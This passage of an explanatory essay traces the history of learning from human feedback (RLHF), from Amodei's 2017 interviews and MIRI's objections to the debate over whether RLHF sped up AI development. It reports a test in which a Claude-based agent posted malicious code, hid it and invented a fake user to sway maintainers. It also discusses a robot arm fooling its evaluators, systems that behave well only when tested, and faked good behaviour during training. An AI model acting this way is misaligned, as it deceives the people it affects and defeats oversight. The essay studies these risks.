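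The arm was, up to a point, an early version of this, since both involve behaviour that looks right to the evaluator. But Christiano's main example was quite different. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent based on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on the software-sharing site GitHub. When human maintainers got in its way, it tried to hide what it had done and created a fake user to persuade them that the code was acceptable.

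These maintainers were an obstacle to the agent's task, not its graders, and it wrote messages meant to change what they believed. The arm had no information about anyone's beliefs and had just ended up where the camera couldn't see the gap. The Claude case is therefore much better evidence of strategic deception than the arm is, but weaker evidence that human approval teaches models to deceive, because Field's account doesn't trace the behaviour to human ratings.

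The remedy also doesn't fully carry over to systems that can recognise a test. White lines helped because the arm behaved the same way regardless of who was watching or what they could see. A system that can recognise a test may behave well during it, however clearly evaluators can see, and differently elsewhere. In an interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano expected better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models, but he did not think any single current approach had better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

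## How did Dario Amodei explain the work in July 2017, and was he right to call it safety research?

Amodei explained the work at length in an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast released on 21 July 2017. He told Wiblin that the paper had appeared about three weeks earlier, so they probably spoke in the first days of July. OpenAI's post had warned that handwritten goals can go wrong, and Amodei tried to explain why they nearly always will for the tasks people care about most.

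### Why a good conversation is hard to put into code

Amodei said that most real-life goals are much harder to score than a game of chess or Go. A personal assistant should arrange someone's schedule and make their life easier, but shouldn't pass their private information to their boss. Much of this depends on context, and so does holding a good conversation.

Amodei argued that a full description of good conversation would contain a very large number of bits of information. A reward function that covered everything would take a programmer a very long time to write and would probably contain mistakes, while a short one would leave out most of what makes a conversation good.

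The argument is about goals that nobody could write down correctly even with great care. The CoastRunners boat, which Amodei also described to Wiblin, isn't really an example, because finishing a race quickly is a simple goal and the researchers happened to reward something else.

The argument against handwritten goals is persuasive, but it also raises a problem for human feedback. A choice between two clips conveys about one bit, so the 5,500 choices behind an Atari agent carry about 690 bytes, roughly as much as a hundred words of plain text. The 900 choices behind the backflip carry about 113 bytes, probably less than the few lines of code in OpenAI's handwritten version. If good conversation takes more information than a programmer can write down, a few thousand choices won't supply it either.

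The rest has to come from the network that learns from the clicks. The reward predictors of 2017 started with no knowledge of the world. A language model trained on a lot of text already has some knowledge of what a good conversation looks like, so human choices only have to guide it. Amodei and several colleagues later came to a similar view. In *Building Anthropic*, a conversation among Anthropic's founders that the company published, one of them recalled their excitement that language models would have to pick up people's implicit knowledge.

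The team was already trying this when Amodei spoke to Wiblin. Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, recalled that he and Alec Radford, an OpenAI researcher, built a prototype with language models in mid-2017, but it didn't look promising enough to develop further. OpenAI completed its first RLHF project on language models in 2019. So the method could not yet handle Amodei's best example of why it was needed.

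### Correcting the goal step by step

A learned goal can be wrong too. Amodei said people find this out during training, because the agent acts on its current estimate of what they want and they see the results. He paraphrased the question they answer as "Of the things I'm now doing, which do you want more?" The early choices are crude, such as between a clip of Pong in which the agent wins a point and one in which it loses a point. Later clips differ more subtly, so the predictor learns finer distinctions.

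Amodei called this "gradual preference elicitation" and thought it helped with the problem the boat had illustrated. It has an advantage over writing a reward function in code, because an evaluator can watch what the system does, while a programmer has to imagine what the function will lead to.

But the evaluator can only correct what shows up in the clip. Suppose the personal assistant in Amodei's example writes a polite, efficient email to the evaluator's boss that gives away something private. The evaluator may approve it and learn about the damage a week later. Longer clips would help, but they take longer to judge, and the method was meant to reduce the human time needed.

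Amodei was modest about the result, calling it "one little bit of progress" on a single safety problem. He said that the method still had to scale, that there were other safety problems, and that "you don't want AI systems tricking you". He did not elaborate on the last point, although OpenAI had published the animation of the grasping arm only weeks before. Critics later gave deception much more attention. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* cites the arm and quotes the complaint that RLHF trains a system to do whatever makes a person press the "approve" button, even if that means deceiving them.

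One remedy Amodei mentioned was transparency, meaning ways to see why a neural network does what it does. He hoped this would reveal when a system was doing the right thing for the wrong reasons. Comparing clips can't reveal that, because clips show only what the system did.

### Why start with simple systems?

Amodei had worked on speech recognition before he joined OpenAI. He told Wiblin that a system trained on 10,000 hours of American speech could be perfect for American speakers and terrible for British or Indian ones, and give no sign that anything was wrong. He wanted general principles for preventing such failures. He felt that the AI safety community's writing offered few, because it discussed AGI in very abstract terms and rarely suggested anything a researcher could do. Most machine learning researchers, meanwhile, thought AI safety was about machines turning on their creators.

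Amodei's strategy was to look for problems that weak and powerful systems share, so that researchers could study them in existing systems and update their techniques as the systems became stronger. His main example was distributional shift. Google's photo software had labelled a Black person as a gorilla because most of the people in its training photos were white. The same problem could cause a much more powerful system, such as an AGI that learned in a simulation, to accidentally break things in the real world.

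Amodei conceded that powerful systems would almost certainly have problems of their own, but he doubted that anyone could identify them yet and thought it better to start with the problems people could already see. He also spoke of a "magic of empiricism", arguing that people who reason about a topic at length without testing anything can easily lose touch with reality. He made a similar case to Wired. According to Axios' *Google and Musk move to prevent AI apocalypse* (2017), he recommended studying "the relatively mundane things that go wrong in AI systems today", which seemed saner to him than warning about a problem fifty years away.

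Around the same week, Amodei gave a more urgent reason for the work to Jeff Kaufman (2017), who published his notes as *Conversation with Dario Amodei*. Amodei said that an intelligent system has to predict its environment, act on its predictions, and have complex goals. Researchers had mostly worked on prediction and action, since goals such as winning at Go or recognising handwriting are easy to specify. If those two abilities got far enough ahead, people might reach AGI with very little practice at specifying complicated goals. This danger would be greater the sooner AGI came.

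Kaufman replied by asking why anyone should do this work for altruistic reasons, since companies also want their systems to do what people want. Amodei answered that the work is somewhat useful in the short run but much more useful in the long run, so companies will tend to invest too little in it. There were also more promising ideas than researchers, so the interests of a few people could decide what got done.

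The strategy's weakness is that it depends on choosing problems that will still matter later. The arm's blind spot has an obvious counterpart in language models, but no agent in 2017 could have recognised that it was being tested and changed its behaviour. One of the founders in Anthropic's conversation said that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had not held up very well as a list of problems, but still thought it was important because it got researchers from several institutions to agree that safety deserved serious attention.

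### MIRI's case for working on the theory first

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, took almost the opposite approach, which Amodei told Wiblin relied more on mathematics and formal logic. He disagreed with people there who thought that an AI catastrophe was the default outcome, or that avoiding one required solving "some incredibly hard math problem". He was open to mathematics, and could imagine neural networks guiding formal reasoning that came with guarantees. But he was "pretty suspicious" of research without experiments to correct it, because "it's really easy for people to fool themselves".

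This disagreement went back at least to October 2013, when Amodei was a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford. He, Jacob Steinhardt and Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell met MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser to discuss the institute's plans. According to the transcript in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Karnofsky began by saying that he often complained with Amodei and Steinhardt about MIRI's strategy, and added that he didn't really know what MIRI was doing or why.

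In MIRI's 2014 summary of the disagreements, Yudkowsky described an AI whose goal is to produce smiling faces rather than happiness, and which therefore fills the universe with them. Amodei and Steinhardt found this class of failure implausible. Three years later, Amodei used the CoastRunners boat to warn people about mistaken goals. The boat made the same basic mistake as Yudkowsky's AI, but it did no harm, so it doesn't confirm his prediction about the universe.

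Yudkowsky also argued that a safe AI could not rest on people observing that its past behaviour "seemed 'nice'" and applying statistics to those observations. Amodei and his colleagues built something close to this in 2017. Yudkowsky wanted a goal that people could inspect, but the reward predictor is a neural network that they can only test.

In *MIRI's Approach*, MIRI (2015) accepted that extensive testing was essential, but argued that "trial and error alone won't cut it" for a machine smarter than people. As an example, it gave a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One design used the circuit board's tracks as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. Tests on a simulated board would have missed this unless somebody had thought to simulate radio waves.

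MIRI therefore looked for problems that nobody could solve even under much easier conditions. Suppose a programmer has a computer the size of Jupiter and wants it to make as much diamond as possible. Nobody knows how to write that program, because it would have to locate carbon atoms in its own model of the world and keep doing so after it discovered new physics. A supervisor could instead press a reward button whenever the machine seemed to be making diamond. MIRI agreed that this was much easier, but doubted that good behaviour in a highly intelligent system would always amount to maximising a reward "controlled by a significantly less intelligent system".

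That objection applies to human comparisons as well as to a button, and Amodei did not answer it in the interview. But the oscillator supports his side a little, because an experiment on real hardware revealed the radio. MIRI even claimed some support from Shane Legg, who later co-wrote the 2017 paper, because his theoretical work had described how to solve reinforcement learning problems with unlimited computing power.

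Amodei and MIRI disagreed mainly about which problems to choose. MIRI deliberately picked ones that ordinary AI research was unlikely to solve. This avoids duplicating what companies will do anyway, but makes it hard to tell whether the research is making progress. Amodei wanted safety research to be worth doing as ordinary AI research, because that would make it harder for researchers to fool themselves. Progress is then easy to measure, but some of it may have little to do with safety.

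MIRI made policy its first objective in 2023. This counts against its earlier programme as a practical plan, but its criticism of human feedback could be right even if its alternative failed.

### Was it just machine learning?

Some of Amodei's colleagues raised the problem with his rule. He told Wiblin that most people at OpenAI thought safety issues worth considering, but many doubted that anyone could do concrete work on them yet. *Concrete Problems* and the new paper were attempts to change their minds. This may be why he took an interest in how the experiment would look. Christiano had considered simulating the human answers with a program, but recalled that Amodei, then his manager, convinced him that real human feedback would be "more compelling".

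The paper won over some colleagues. Others replied that it was machine learning, and that they didn't see what it had to do with AGI. Amodei admitted that they could be right if the final systems turned out to be too different for the work to matter. He said he would be "pretty happy in that world", because he would still have done worthwhile machine learning, and safety research would have had to wait.

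The colleagues were wrong to doubt that the method would matter for later systems. In early 2022 OpenAI published InstructGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3 trained with human feedback to follow instructions better. In a blog post, *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, a researcher described it as the culmination of a series of papers that began in 2017, but also recommended it to people who cared only about capabilities (what AI systems can do). An InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) performed as well as a GPT-3 model with 175 billion.

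A method that lets a small model match one more than a hundred times its size is obviously good machine learning, regardless of its effect on safety. Amodei probably would not have seen a conflict between advancing machine learning and improving safety. He had told Wiblin that learned goals made new tasks possible, and that the impact on safety was "obvious" because they also made goals easier to specify.

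In his reply to the colleagues, Amodei considered two possibilities, that the work would make AI safer or that it was harmless machine learning. He didn't consider that it might matter a great deal and bring dangerous systems closer. He came closest to addressing that elsewhere in the interview, when Wiblin asked whether worries about safety might delay useful technology. Amodei said that he wasn't trying to slow AI down, and that his work might even accelerate it "a little bit", though this was "probably a minor effect".

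It was fair to call the work safety research because it addressed a problem Amodei and his co-authors had already described as a safety problem, and they chose it for that reason. But the label describes their aim, and whether the work made the world safer depends largely on how minor the acceleration was.

### Did RLHF speed up the race?

Christiano addressed this question in January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He wrote that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he talked to, and many alignment researchers, thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements. They therefore had little interest in deeper problems, such as results that people can't evaluate, or a system that behaves well only until it is powerful enough to misbehave. He had worked on RLHF partly to get researchers to take up those problems. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI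 systems debate each other in front of a human judge, also needed the same technical components.

Christiano wrote that researchers should have to show that their work addresses important failures, rather than rely on "a vague association" between progress in RLHF and progress in safety. This is a stricter standard than Amodei applied in 2017 with the word "obvious."

Christiano thought RLHF was not very important commercially, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. His "wild" guess was that all his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI perhaps a few days closer.

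Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed strongly in the comments. He argued that RLHF was almost the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and so deserved most of the credit for ChatGPT's success. That success had set off a race between Google and Microsoft, and he compared its effect to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. He said he had been warning people for two years that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling language models.

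Christiano answered that ChatGPT succeeded because it was a conversational assistant that anyone could try, at a time when the public had not noticed how good language models had become. He thought people would have found out soon anyway, and that a version trained only to imitate good dialogues would have had much the same effect.

There was only a little evidence on this. In 2022, OpenAI had released two similar models, one that learned from demonstrations and highly rated answers and one that used RLHF. Christiano had seen only modest differences between them. Habryka pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had become notorious for its aggressive behaviour and seemed to have been built without RLHF. He thought this showed that RLHF could determine whether a company can sell a product. But the claim about Bing's training was an outsider's guess, and another commenter thought Microsoft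 had just done a poor job.

They eventually put numbers on their disagreement. Christiano estimated that ChatGPT's release had brought AGI forward by one to four weeks, while Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks and attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF. Both estimates were rough guesses. Habryka also worried that regulation would become much harder with Microsoft and Google in the race, which an estimate in weeks doesn't capture.

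Another critic noticed a tension in Christiano's defence. If companies would have developed RLHF anyway, safety researchers did little harm by developing it first, but also little good. Christiano replied that doing something sooner and in a different way matters. This is reasonable, but it applies to the harm as well as the good. His reply also fits poorly with Amodei's 2017 argument to Kaufman that the work was justified because companies would invest too little in it.

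Christiano was more willing to concede two other points. He had expected the more ambitious methods to start working with much smaller language models than they did, and was wrong by a factor of about a hundred. So researchers could perhaps have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on something else. He also granted that there would be a strong argument against having done the work if the approach could not succeed for powerful AI, as MIRI's researchers tended to believe, but he did not share that belief. One of the main worries was that AI systems would learn to fake good behaviour during training, even if developers took simple precautions. Christiano thought the existing arguments made this plausible, but did not justify being 90 percent sure of it rather than 50 percent.

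Christiano thought the most serious argument for a harmful effect concerned safety researchers who helped to train large language models, rather than RLHF itself. But the two are harder to separate than his distinction suggests. In Anthropic's conversation, Amodei said that RLHF was "the whole reason for scaling these models up", since the earlier ones "weren't smart enough" for it. Another founder added that the scaling work had taken place within OpenAI's safety team, partly because the team wanted to forecast AI progress and thought good forecasts would make people take safety seriously.

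"The whole reason" must be an exaggeration, then, and Radford had developed the first GPT model without any connection to alignment. But *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, names Amodei, Brown and Christiano, half of the 2017 paper's authors, among a small group whose technical work enabled OpenAI to release ChatGPT. If Amodei's recollection is even partly right, the 2017 work had more than a minor effect on the speed of AI development, mainly by giving a safety team a reason to build much larger models and less by making chatbots pleasant to use.
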